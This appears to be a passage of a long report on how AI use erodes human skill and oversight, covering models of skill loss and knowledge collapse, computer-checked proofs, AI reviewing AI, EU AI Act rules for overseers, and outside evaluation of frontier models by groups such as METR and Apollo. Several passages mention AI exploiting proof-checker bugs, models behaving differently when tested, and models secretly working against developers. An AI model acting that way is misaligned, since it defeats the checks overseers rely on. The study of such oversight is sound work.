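An organisation that has let its reserve run down can hire people who kept their skill elsewhere, unless the whole occupation has made the same choice. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which each person works either unaided or with AI. Three rules govern what they do:

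- Payoff is what a person's work is worth. Unaided work is worth the person's own skill, between 0 and 1. Work done with AI is worth a fixed benefit, the same for experts and beginners.
- Skill climbs towards 1 while a person works unaided and falls towards 0 while they use AI. In the main example, people reconsider how they work about once a week and skill takes about five weeks to adapt, so an expert who uses AI for five weeks keeps 37 percent of their skill.
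- Imitation spreads habits. When reconsidering, a person looks at a random colleague and is more likely to copy one who earns more. An AI user earning 0.6 who meets an expert earning 1 will copy the expert with a probability of 66 percent.

The imitator copies the expert's way of working without gaining the expert's skill. Someone who gives up AI after months of use may at first earn 0.1 instead of 1.

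This makes it harder to leave AI than to adopt it. Experts who all earn 1 take up AI only if its benefit exceeds 1. In a population that has relied on AI for a long time, the first person to give it up has almost no skill. They attract few imitators until their skill returns, and may go back to AI before then. Unaided work spreads only if each person who tries it persuades more than one other on average before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens when their average skill during the attempt is higher than AI's benefit. In the main example, the benefit has to fall below about 0.32 for unaided work to spread.

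When AI's benefit is between 0.32 and 1, the outcome depends on history. Consider a population of experts when the benefit is 0.9, so nobody gains by using AI. A price cut then raises the benefit to 1.1. People see colleagues earning more with AI and copy them, and their skills fade. When the price goes back up and the benefit returns to 0.9, they would all be better off with their old skills, but anyone who gives up AI earns very little for weeks. The population therefore stays with AI and earns 0.9 instead of 1.

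These thresholds hold only if people almost never switch for reasons unrelated to pay, such as curiosity or an outage. If one reconsideration in 200 is random, experts adopt AI at a benefit of 0.91 and the population returns to unaided work at 0.40. If one in 50 is random, the thresholds are 0.82 and 0.48, so experts would adopt AI at a benefit of 0.9 without any price cut.

In Lambiotte's own, larger example of a temporary advantage, the benefit rises from 0.6 to 1.2 and then falls back, and one reconsideration in 50 is random. When the rise lasted 15 weeks, the population returned to mostly unaided work in all 20 simulations. When it lasted 16 weeks, the population stayed with AI in six of the 20, and at 17 weeks it did so in all of them. A few months of low prices could therefore have a lasting effect in this model, but the timing depends on the assumption that people reconsider weekly.

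If people relearn a skill twice as fast, the threshold for returning rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so training those who give up AI makes a return easier. A tool that halves the speed at which its users lose skill does not change that threshold, but the temporary advantage then has to last about 21 weeks instead of 16 to trap the population.

This model doesn't include people checking each other's work, so it applies to oversight only if skill in checking behaves like skill in doing the work. Returning to unaided work could be even harder for checkers. People copy colleagues whose success they can see, and a skilled checker's success is often hard to see because the errors they catch never reach a customer. But employers often decide which tools their staff use and can make them return to unaided work, as the managers of the Finnish accounting firm did.

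### A skilled group and a dependent group

A worker can become trapped without imitating anyone. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier models of a single person, in which competence and reliance on a tool can tip from one lasting state into another. The paper's own model, published a month before Lambiotte's and closely related to it, shows that a population can also split into people who keep their skill and people who lose it.

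Whether this happens depends on a ratio, ρ, between how long people keep to one way of working and how quickly skill changes:

ρ = 0.693 × (time people keep to one way of working) / (half-life of an unpractised skill)

Earlier research suggests that unused cognitive skills have half-lives of weeks to months. With a half-life of ten weeks, ρ is about 0.07 for people who switch between AI and unaided work about once a week, and 3.6 for those who switch about once a year. On average, people currently working unaided are ahead of AI users by ρ/(1 + ρ) on the scale from 0 to 1, which is about 0.06 for weekly switching and 0.78 for yearly switching.

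Two populations can therefore show the same AI use and average skill in a survey but have very different distributions of skill. In one illustration by Frigerio and colleagues, 40 percent of people use AI and average skill is about 0.6, however often people switch between using AI and working without it. If they switch often, nearly everyone's skill is close to 0.6, but if they rarely switch, most people's skill is close to either 0 or 1, which is called skill polarisation.

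The split population may be safer for oversight. If finding an error takes a skill of 0.9, almost nobody in the uniform population will find it, while many people in the split one could. The split population is also less likely to become locked in to AI, because its unaided workers remain skilled and others can see that working without AI is worthwhile. But its safety depends on assigning the checking to people who can still do it. The split is also one way understanding can become concentrated among fewer people without any company taking it from workers.

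Lambiotte also finds that average skill alone does not determine whether a population keeps using AI. In one set of simulations, every population started with 70 percent of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Some returned entirely to unaided work and others ended up with everyone using AI, depending on who had the skill at the start. A unit of skill held by someone working unaided contributed about three times as much to a return to unaided work as a unit held by an AI user, whose skill was fading.

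Both models also allow for AI-assisted work to lose value as more people use similar tools, because it becomes less original, and this can limit adoption. On a scale where an expert's unaided work is worth 1, the loss of skill pushes people towards AI with a strength of 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.5 when ρ is 1. If universal use would reduce the value of AI-assisted work by 0.25, the loss of skill has the stronger effect and reliance can reinforce itself, as in the loops that researchers drew for the Finnish accountants. If it would reduce the value by 0.6, the loss of originality has the stronger effect, and the population settles into a stable mixture of AI users and unaided workers.

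This brake probably does little to protect checking skill, because a correct verdict on a contract is just as useful when other reviewers reach it too, unlike a story, which loses some of its appeal if it resembles many others.

### When shared knowledge runs down

Workers who solve a problem often leave a record that others can use, such as a published case or an answer on a forum. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) examine what happens to this shared knowledge if AI gives people the answers they need for their own cases.

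The model divides knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge is useful to everyone, like a doctor's understanding of how a disease works. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms. In the model, knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge. People who make an effort to learn gain knowledge of their own case and also add a little to the stock of general knowledge, but they make the effort only for the sake of their own case. AI gives advice about the case and, in the basic version of the model, adds nothing to the general stock.

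The stock, X, measures how precisely the community knows the current state of its field. It grows with what people learn and shrinks as the world changes:

1/X next period = 1/(X + new knowledge) + change in the world

If X is 1, people add 1, and the change in the world is 0.5, the right-hand side is 1/2 + 0.5 = 1, so X stays at 1. If AI then leads people to halve their contribution, X falls to about 0.86 in the next period and eventually settles at about 0.78. These numbers are invented, but they show that a fall in effort does not by itself make shared knowledge collapse.

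A collapse also requires that, as the stock shrinks, learning about one's own case becomes less worthwhile, so people make even less effort. How much effort falls depends on its elasticity, the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1 percent. A 10 percent fall in the reward cuts effort by about 19 percent if the elasticity is 2, and by about 41 percent if it is 5.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that collapse can become a trap only if the elasticity is above 4. When little knowledge is left, the effort needed to keep the stock of knowledge X from shrinking is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, the chosen effort falls faster than the required effort as X shrinks, and the remaining knowledge is eventually lost.

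Even then, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is. Below a certain accuracy, a community keeps much of its general knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses it all. Above that accuracy, every community loses all of it, and even excellent advice about individual cases becomes useless. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but there is no tipping point.

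More accurate AI therefore makes people better off up to a point and worse off beyond it. Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-phase policy, which an MIT Stone Center summary describes as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The moratorium is unnecessary if the stock of shared knowledge is still large enough. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help in the model, because the same effort then adds more to that stock.

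### Objections to the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (not Lovett's paper of the same main title) that popular accounts turned this conditional result into a claim that AI is mathematically certain to destroy human knowledge. They point out that the result depends on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. It probably differs a lot between occupations. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability, so they may keep learning even when AI gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that professional standards can make effort less elastic.

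Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has given biologists a large body of public results. AI could also help people share more of what they learn, for example by helping a doctor write up a difficult case for publication. The assumption is least realistic in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check an answer.

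Acemoglu and colleagues examine this possibility in an extension of their model. If AI steadily produces new general knowledge, the stock of that knowledge can no longer fall to zero. It can still settle at a low level, and more accurate advice about individual cases still reduces it.

Hollis Robbins criticises the model in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* for leaving out older experts. Everyone in the model is alike, lives for one period and learns only for their own benefit. Real professions have editors, teachers and senior practitioners whose main work is to maintain what others know, and AI does not remove their reason for doing it. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in evolutionary accounts help the young survive and pass on what they know. Their contribution would act like the steady flow of knowledge in the extension, so it too would prevent total collapse without guaranteeing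 a high level of knowledge, and they would need successors.

Kallel and El Louadi doubt that any company would make its own product less accurate, or that governments could agree to enforce a cap on accuracy. Limits within a single profession would be easier, since regulators already restrict some kinds of professional advice. Kallel and El Louadi prefer the model's other recommendation, better ways of collecting and sharing knowledge that people have validated.

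The evidence that the stock of skill is shrinking is partial. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which Stack Overflow questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. But programmers may have moved some of the reasoning they once posted there to private chats and company wikis, and so kept their skill.

### The supply of future reviewers

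Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying that work, which depends on human time and experience, falls much more slowly. They expect a growing range of tasks that AI can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check.

In their account, the supply of people who can check AI's work shrinks in two ways. In the "Missing Junior Loop", firms automate the routine work through which beginners used to become experts. In the "Codifier's Curse", experts turn their own know-how into training data for the systems that replace them. The assistant trained on the best support agents' chats is a small example of the second.

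Catalini and colleagues also argue that a firm can profit from using AI work it has not verified, while other people bear much of the harm from errors. In Gan and Gan's model, with the middle checker, an organisation that bears all the harm from missed errors catches 50 percent of them when the checker first fails. One that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps less skill in reserve and catches 23 percent. Liability rules could narrow that gap, but even the organisation that bears all the harm would not meet a stricter floor unless somebody required it to.

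AI can also provide practice, so the shortage of reviewers is not inevitable. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated exercises to help people master skills faster. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training in which simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical teaching for specific skills. If exercises like these can replace junior work, automating that work need not reduce the supply of experts. It is less clear whether the exercises can reproduce the unexpected cases that turn up in a real job.

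### What would change the results

The models leave out most of the institutions that might preserve skill. Gan and Gan allow an organisation to train its staff but do not model professional schools or licensing bodies. The population models include no employers, teachers or regulators. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss professional standards but do not include an organisation that sets them. These omissions make lasting losses more likely in the models than in a well-organised profession.

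Specialisation could matter as much. If 100 reviewers split 100 hours of unaided work a week equally, one hour each may be too little to stay in practice. If ten of them did all of it, those ten could remain experts. Average skill would fall, but reviewers could still find difficult errors if the right cases went to those ten. None of the models includes this division of work.

AI that teaches its users would directly weaken the traps. In Lambiotte's model, people who kept some skill while using AI would not have to start again from almost nothing. Frigerio and colleagues include a minimum level below which skill does not fall. With a ρ of 1 and a brake of 0.25, the population cannot become locked in if AI users keep about half of an expert's skill. The faster work of the support agents during outages suggests that some tools can leave users with at least that much skill at routine tasks.

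### Measurements that would test the models

Gan and Gan propose a long-running study to test their model. An employer would test everyone's unaided skill, then introduce a checking tool to its teams in a random order. Researchers would record how much each team practised, trained and relied on the tool, and would retest people without it at intervals. Because some teams would still be waiting for the tool, researchers could separate its effects from other changes over time, which the Polish colonoscopy study could not do reliably. They could also assign extra training at random to see whether it replaces the lost practice.

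The tests would need many cases. Even with 100 faulty and 100 sound items, the squared d′ has a standard error of about 0.8, while the example reviewers' skill would fall by only 0.37 in one period without practice or training. The researchers would therefore have to pool results from many people or wait longer between tests. If unaided skill held steady despite much less practice, or if cheap training preserved it, the warning drawn from the model would not apply to that task.

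The same tests could help distinguish lost skill from automation bias. If the reviewers score 2.71 alone and the checker scores 6.25 on the same cases, the two together should score 8.96. A fall in the reviewers' own score indicates weaker unaided performance. A joint score well below the sum means that the reviewers and the checker tend to miss the same errors, or that the reviewers are not making full use of the checker's output, perhaps because they defer to its verdict.

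To test the population models, researchers would need to know how skilled people are without AI and how long they keep to one way of working. Frigerio and colleagues predict that where people rarely switch between ways of working, they will split into a group with high unaided skill and a group with low unaided skill. A study that reported only average scores would miss this split.

The most important quantity to measure for the collapse model is how strongly effort responds to AI. Kallel and El Louadi suggest following teams or firms as they adopt AI at different times, and counting what their members contribute to public forums, shared code and documentation. The study would have to cover several venues so that a move from one to another is not counted as a loss. It should also distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, since Kallel and El Louadi think the second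 group would contribute more to a collapse. The study would measure only the short-run response, while a collapse depends on how people behave over many years, after professions have had time to change their rules.

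## Computer-checked proofs: verification without the reader's expertise

Someone who cannot find two numbers that multiply to 8,051 can easily confirm that 83 and 97 do. If all of AI's work were this easy to check, losing the skill to produce it would matter little. This is the strongest objection to the argument's third link, that oversight depends on people's checking skill. The best examples are proofs that a computer can check, because they cover results that very few people could follow. They also bear on the fourth link, since a checker that anyone can run might make up for skill that people lose.

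### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, which can take experts months. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous problem about whole numbers. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

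Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer do this checking. The author writes the theorem in Lean's formal language and then supplies every step. A proof that two even numbers add up to an even number might go like this:

1. Define a number as even if it equals 2 times some whole number.
2. Write the two even numbers as 2j and 2k.
3. Their sum is 2j + 2k, which equals 2(j + k) by an earlier theorem.
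4. Since j + k is a whole number, the sum fits the definition.

If the author wrote 2jk in the third step, Lean would reject the proof. A small part of Lean, the kernel, does the final check, and everything else only generates steps for it to check. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI invents nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. An author could cheat by adding the desired theorem as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, but Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses. Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and its 13 million lines rest on only Lean's three standard axioms.

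Readers still have to trust the kernel, since a bug in it could let a false proof through. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether an AI has exploited such a bug. The kernel's small size helps, because experts can examine it closely and write a second program to check the same proof.

They also have to trust that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the example had defined an even number as 4 times a whole number. Lean would still confirm that two even numbers add up to an even number, although 6 would no longer count as even. For a well-known theorem, a program called a comparator can check that the statement matches one that other people have already written, but a new theorem may have no existing statement to compare against. Anthropic used a comparator to match Claude's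 statement of Fermat's Last Theorem to the version in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean.

### A theorem that few people could have checked

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. Choosing one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and multiplying them together gives one product. The permanent is the sum of the products from every possible choice. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. For the table containing the numbers 1 to 9 in order, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450, as Gil (2026) shows in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*.

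A table with three rows has six of these products, but one with 20 rows has more than two quintillion. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps for a 20-row table. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications. As the table grows, the number of operations must eventually exceed any fixed power of its size. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that this does not settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, because ordinary computers can also manipulate the individual digits of a number.

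*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. A non-specialist can download the Lean files, run the checker and see that it accepts every step, without trusting Claude, Anthropic or a referee. Lean accepted the proof before any mathematician had read all of it.

A non-specialist would find it much harder to confirm that the files define everything correctly. If the definition of a calculation had accidentally left out multiplication, no calculation could produce the permanent of a large table, and Lean would accept an easy proof of a statement that looked like the real theorem. A specialist would probably spot this quickly, since the definitions that matter are far shorter than the proof. The checker reduces the amount of expert work, but some is still needed.

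Lean also cannot show how important the theorem is, so most readers have to trust experts' judgement on that. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, cites two outside researchers. Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, while Varun Kanade of Oxford says the P and NP question still needs new methods.

### What Claude proved about 123 software libraries

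Programmers can also use proof checkers to show that a program has a stated property. This is called formal verification, and it used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the start-up Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

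The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. Even a billion successful runs cannot guarantee that the next input will be safe. Claude proved such a guarantee for 239 of these test programs, and Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, confirmed the proofs. The work took a few weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits:

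| The proofs cover | They do not cover |
|---|---|
| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong answers |
| The 239 test programs | Other ways of using the libraries |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips | Other chips, or several threads at once |
| A mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory | Real systems, where they differ from the model |

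An image library could return the wrong picture every time and still satisfy these proofs. Claude also had to fix bugs in some libraries first, so the proofs for those libraries apply only to the repaired versions. But using existing tests was a sensible safeguard, because it meant Claude did not choose what counted as a failure.

Google DeepMind's work on Signal, the encrypted messaging service, covers more than crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report proofs of several security properties, including that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines state the security properties and describe how the chip behaves. They are 250 times shorter than the proof, but they would still fill about 500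 pages, and a reader would need to know cryptography to judge them.

More people could learn to do this reading. *libshrincs* (2026), a cryptographic library intended for Bitcoin, has a tutorial by its author that teaches reviewers to examine the definitions without knowing the proof language.

### Errors that a proof leaves in place

Verified software can still fail. Ten AI agents wrote and verified a version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing data. *Who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break it with automated tools and Claude. In 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in the program's own code. They did find one in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs had assumed was correct. They also found that an attacker could stop the program from working by exploiting a part that no proof covered.

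A mistake in the specification, the formal statement of what a program should do, is harder to detect, because the proof then confirms that the program meets the wrong specification. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports a wrong rounding constant in the specification for a verified encryption library. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen, the library's developer, so its account is one-sided, but others can check the constant against the published encryption standard.

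Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and its assumptions. They work for a company that sells help with that work, but the two failures support their view. Keles adds that AI has greatly increased the amount of "formally verified" software. When each proof took years, other researchers studied it, and its author's reputation depended on proving something worthwhile. Few people will look that closely at thousands of AI-written specifications.

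### Where the NSA's numbers came from

Some answers are easy to check without a formal proof. Since 2000, a US standard for digital signatures has used a set of elliptic curves, equations that let a computer confirm who signed a message. A published number called a seed determines part of each equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. If it knew of a secret weakness that affected a few curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. The suspicion that it had done so was reasonable, since the NSA had put a backdoor in another standard, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*.

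People had looked for the origin of the seeds for years. The most popular story was that an NSA employee had made them from a joke phrase, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) reported that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from a computer's clock. An internal version of Claude had found this in under half an hour.

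Anyone who can write a short program can check this by starting the same generator from the same clock reading and comparing the output with the published seed. A coincidental match is practically impossible, because the clock has about 4 billion possible readings and the chance that any of them would reproduce an unrelated seed of that length is less than one in 10³⁸. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

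The check confirms where the seeds came from, but judging how much safer that makes the curves takes a cryptographer. Anthropic now considers a backdoor much less plausible. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) lists some remaining questions, such as why the NSA skipped some usable seeds.

Here AI helped outsiders examine a decision that a secretive agency had left unexplained for 26 years. This strengthened distributed oversight without anyone having to become more skilled. But the outsider that found the answer was an AI company using a model unavailable to the public. People without such a model could check the answer but might not have been able to find it.

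### Proof without understanding

Mathematicians value a famous problem partly for what they learn by solving it, and an AI's proof can settle the problem without teaching them much. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, says that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's version, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard also told Anthropic that the same techniques could find errors in published mathematics and give referees less to do. These views are compatible because a mathematician can be sure that a theorem is true without knowing why.

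People can confirm that a computer-checked proof is valid without understanding the mathematics, but they need some understanding of it to judge whether the definitions are right and whether a theorem supports what a company says about it. Mathematicians have usually learned to make these judgements by working through proofs themselves. If AI takes over that work, newcomers may not learn to read a formal statement critically. Organisations may also invest less in the skill as automated checks improve, as in Gan and Gan's model. Nobody has yet tested whether this is happening.

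Software raises a similar problem. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) observes that AI agents leave people with an incomplete understanding of the programs the agents write, and sees this as a reason for the new interest in verification. A proof can assure a team that its program has a particular property, but it doesn't help the team notice that they should have asked for another property.

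### Work that has no formal statement

Most of the work in the earlier sections cannot be checked this way. A doctor cannot derive a diagnosis from axioms, and a growth missed in a colonoscopy may stay hidden for years. Policy advice is even harder to check, because a government that follows an AI's advice on housing may wait years for the results and cannot rerun those years with a different policy. People may also disagree about whether cheaper homes or more green space would count as success.

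Keles makes a similar distinction within software by comparing it to a car. Engineers can say precisely what an engine or a database should do, but no formula describes a good seat or a good user interface.

Software can still check parts of these jobs, such as whether a drug dose is within its limits or whether a court case cited in a contract dispute exists. The Finnish firm's depreciation work followed fixed rules, so a program could have confirmed that every difference between the accounts and the tax figures belonged to an asset. But someone would have had to ask for that check. The accountants did not know that the task existed, and they had lost the knowledge needed to write a specification for it.

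Choosing a specification is itself a judgement of this kind. In the earlier example of a program that deletes inactive customers' records, a proof could show that the program deletes the records of exactly those customers who have not logged in for two years, but not that "inactive" should mean this. A more general specification would not avoid the problem, because somebody would still have to judge whether that specification was right.

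### Using one AI to check another

Where no formal statement exists, an organisation can ask a second AI to review the first one's work. Unlike a proof checker, the second AI does not need anyone to define an error in advance. Bugs that break a program's implicit rules, for example, rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

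The weakness of this approach is that the AIs may make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI writes 100 faulty programs and a second AI catches 90 percent of the faults, whatever their cause. Ten remain, and a third AI of the same quality would reduce them to one. But if 30 of the faults come from a misunderstanding that all three AIs share, the second AI catches 63 of the other 70, leaving 37. The third also misses the 30 shared faults, so about 31 remain.

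Models from different developers may share fewer misunderstandings, but they often learn from much of the same text. A proof checker avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules that don't depend on an interpretation of the program's purpose. But if one AI writes both the program and its specification, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the checker will still accept the proof.

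An AI reviewer's complaints are safer to rely on than its approval because, as Keles points out, a person can verify a bug report. If an AI reports that a file crashes a program, a programmer can open the file and see. If it reports no problems, the programmer learns little without knowing which faults it tends to miss. An employer can estimate this by planting errors in the work, as some researchers propose for human reviewers, but only for the kinds of error that somebody there still knows how to recognise.

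## Frontier AI models: who is able to check them

An organisation that uses one AI to check another still needs someone who can recognise the faults that both would miss. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, few people outside the companies that develop them can do this. A fault in one of these models can affect every law firm, hospital and software team that uses it. This case therefore tests the argument's fourth link, that losses add up and nothing offsets them, where failure would matter most. It also tests the separate claim that understanding is becoming concentrated among a few people.

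### What EU law requires of human overseers

The EU AI Act of 2024 has three articles about the people who work with AI. Article 4 requires almost any organisation that supplies or uses an AI system at work to do what it can to give its staff enough "AI literacy". Articles 14 and 26 cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or form part of certain medical devices.

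Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when they behave abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 4 has applied since February 2025. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for most uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone in December 2026. The European Commission also proposed to weaken Article 4, so that governments would encourage AI literacy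 and companies would no longer have to ensure it.

None of the three articles, even in their original form, specifies how an overseer should stay competent. They do not require a minimum amount of practice without the AI, similar to the landings pilots must make, or a test without it. An employer could train a reviewer once and keep the certificate on file while the reviewer's ability to check the AI's work faded.

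The high-risk rules also leave out much of the work described in earlier sections. An AI that drafts contracts, answers customers or writes code usually doesn't count as high-risk, though one that finds growths during a colonoscopy probably does.

### The Commission's powers over developers

The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

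Using these powers takes people who understand how companies train and test models. The Commission's AI Office reported having more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on other things, such as promoting the use of AI. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which could make up for gaps in its own staff. But the group of such experts is small, and some of the best-known already work inside the developers under agreements with them.

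### Who can examine a frontier model

Most outsiders can study a frontier model only by using the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. Developers use new models internally long before they release them, and a model could do serious harm there. The danger also depends on the company's own monitoring and rules, which nobody can judge from the model alone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo, an organisation that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has an interest in this argument because it does the kind of work it recommends. But the reasons are sound, and they divide the people who might check a model by what they can see:

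| Group | What they can usually examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own staff | Models during and after training, training data, internal use | They depend on the company for their jobs and owe it confidentiality |
| Government institutes | Models before or after release | Most rely on developers' cooperation |
| Independent evaluators | Released models, and internal material if a developer allows it | Small teams, working on the developer's terms |
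| Academics | Released models, including those that anyone can download | No view of how companies train and use their best models |

The groups differ greatly in size. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, though only some do research. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government bodies of its kind, has said it employs more than 100 technical staff. Anthropic has given equipment and office space to six employees of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo's team at OpenAI also has six members.

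Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. These figures are old, and they count AI researchers of every kind. The number who could competently examine a frontier model is much smaller and harder to estimate.

### What skilled outsiders found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an expert reader can add. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR agreed because of later evidence,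 including its own tests of the model, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

A less experienced reader could easily have accepted the survey because its conclusion seemed right. Checking it well took considerable skill, and the people who did so worked outside the company.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from the report's internal version. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. The internal version also contained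 examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made its monitoring look weaker. With access to only the public version, the same researchers would have judged the monitoring more favourably, however skilled they were.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed on how much AI had sped up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was substantial but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally consistent with this, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anyone who could read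 both versions would have seen the difference, so outsiders were limited by a lack of access rather than a lack of skill.

### The right to publish

Experts who have seen the evidence may still be unable to show it to anyone else. In November 2026 METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a year of one person's work.

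METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted and to describe in general terms what was missing.

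Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details that speed up one company's research could speed up another's. But readers know only what METR believes and roughly why, and cannot check its reasoning. In the earlier October review, Anthropic had the right to veto the whole document and the right to redact parts of it, but did neither. Readers therefore can't tell from a company's formal powers over a report how much it held back, which makes METR's right to disclose redactions valuable.

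OpenAI made its own agreements that autumn. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The terms of two of these pilots can be compared with METR's study at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
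| What they study | How much AI speeds up research | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
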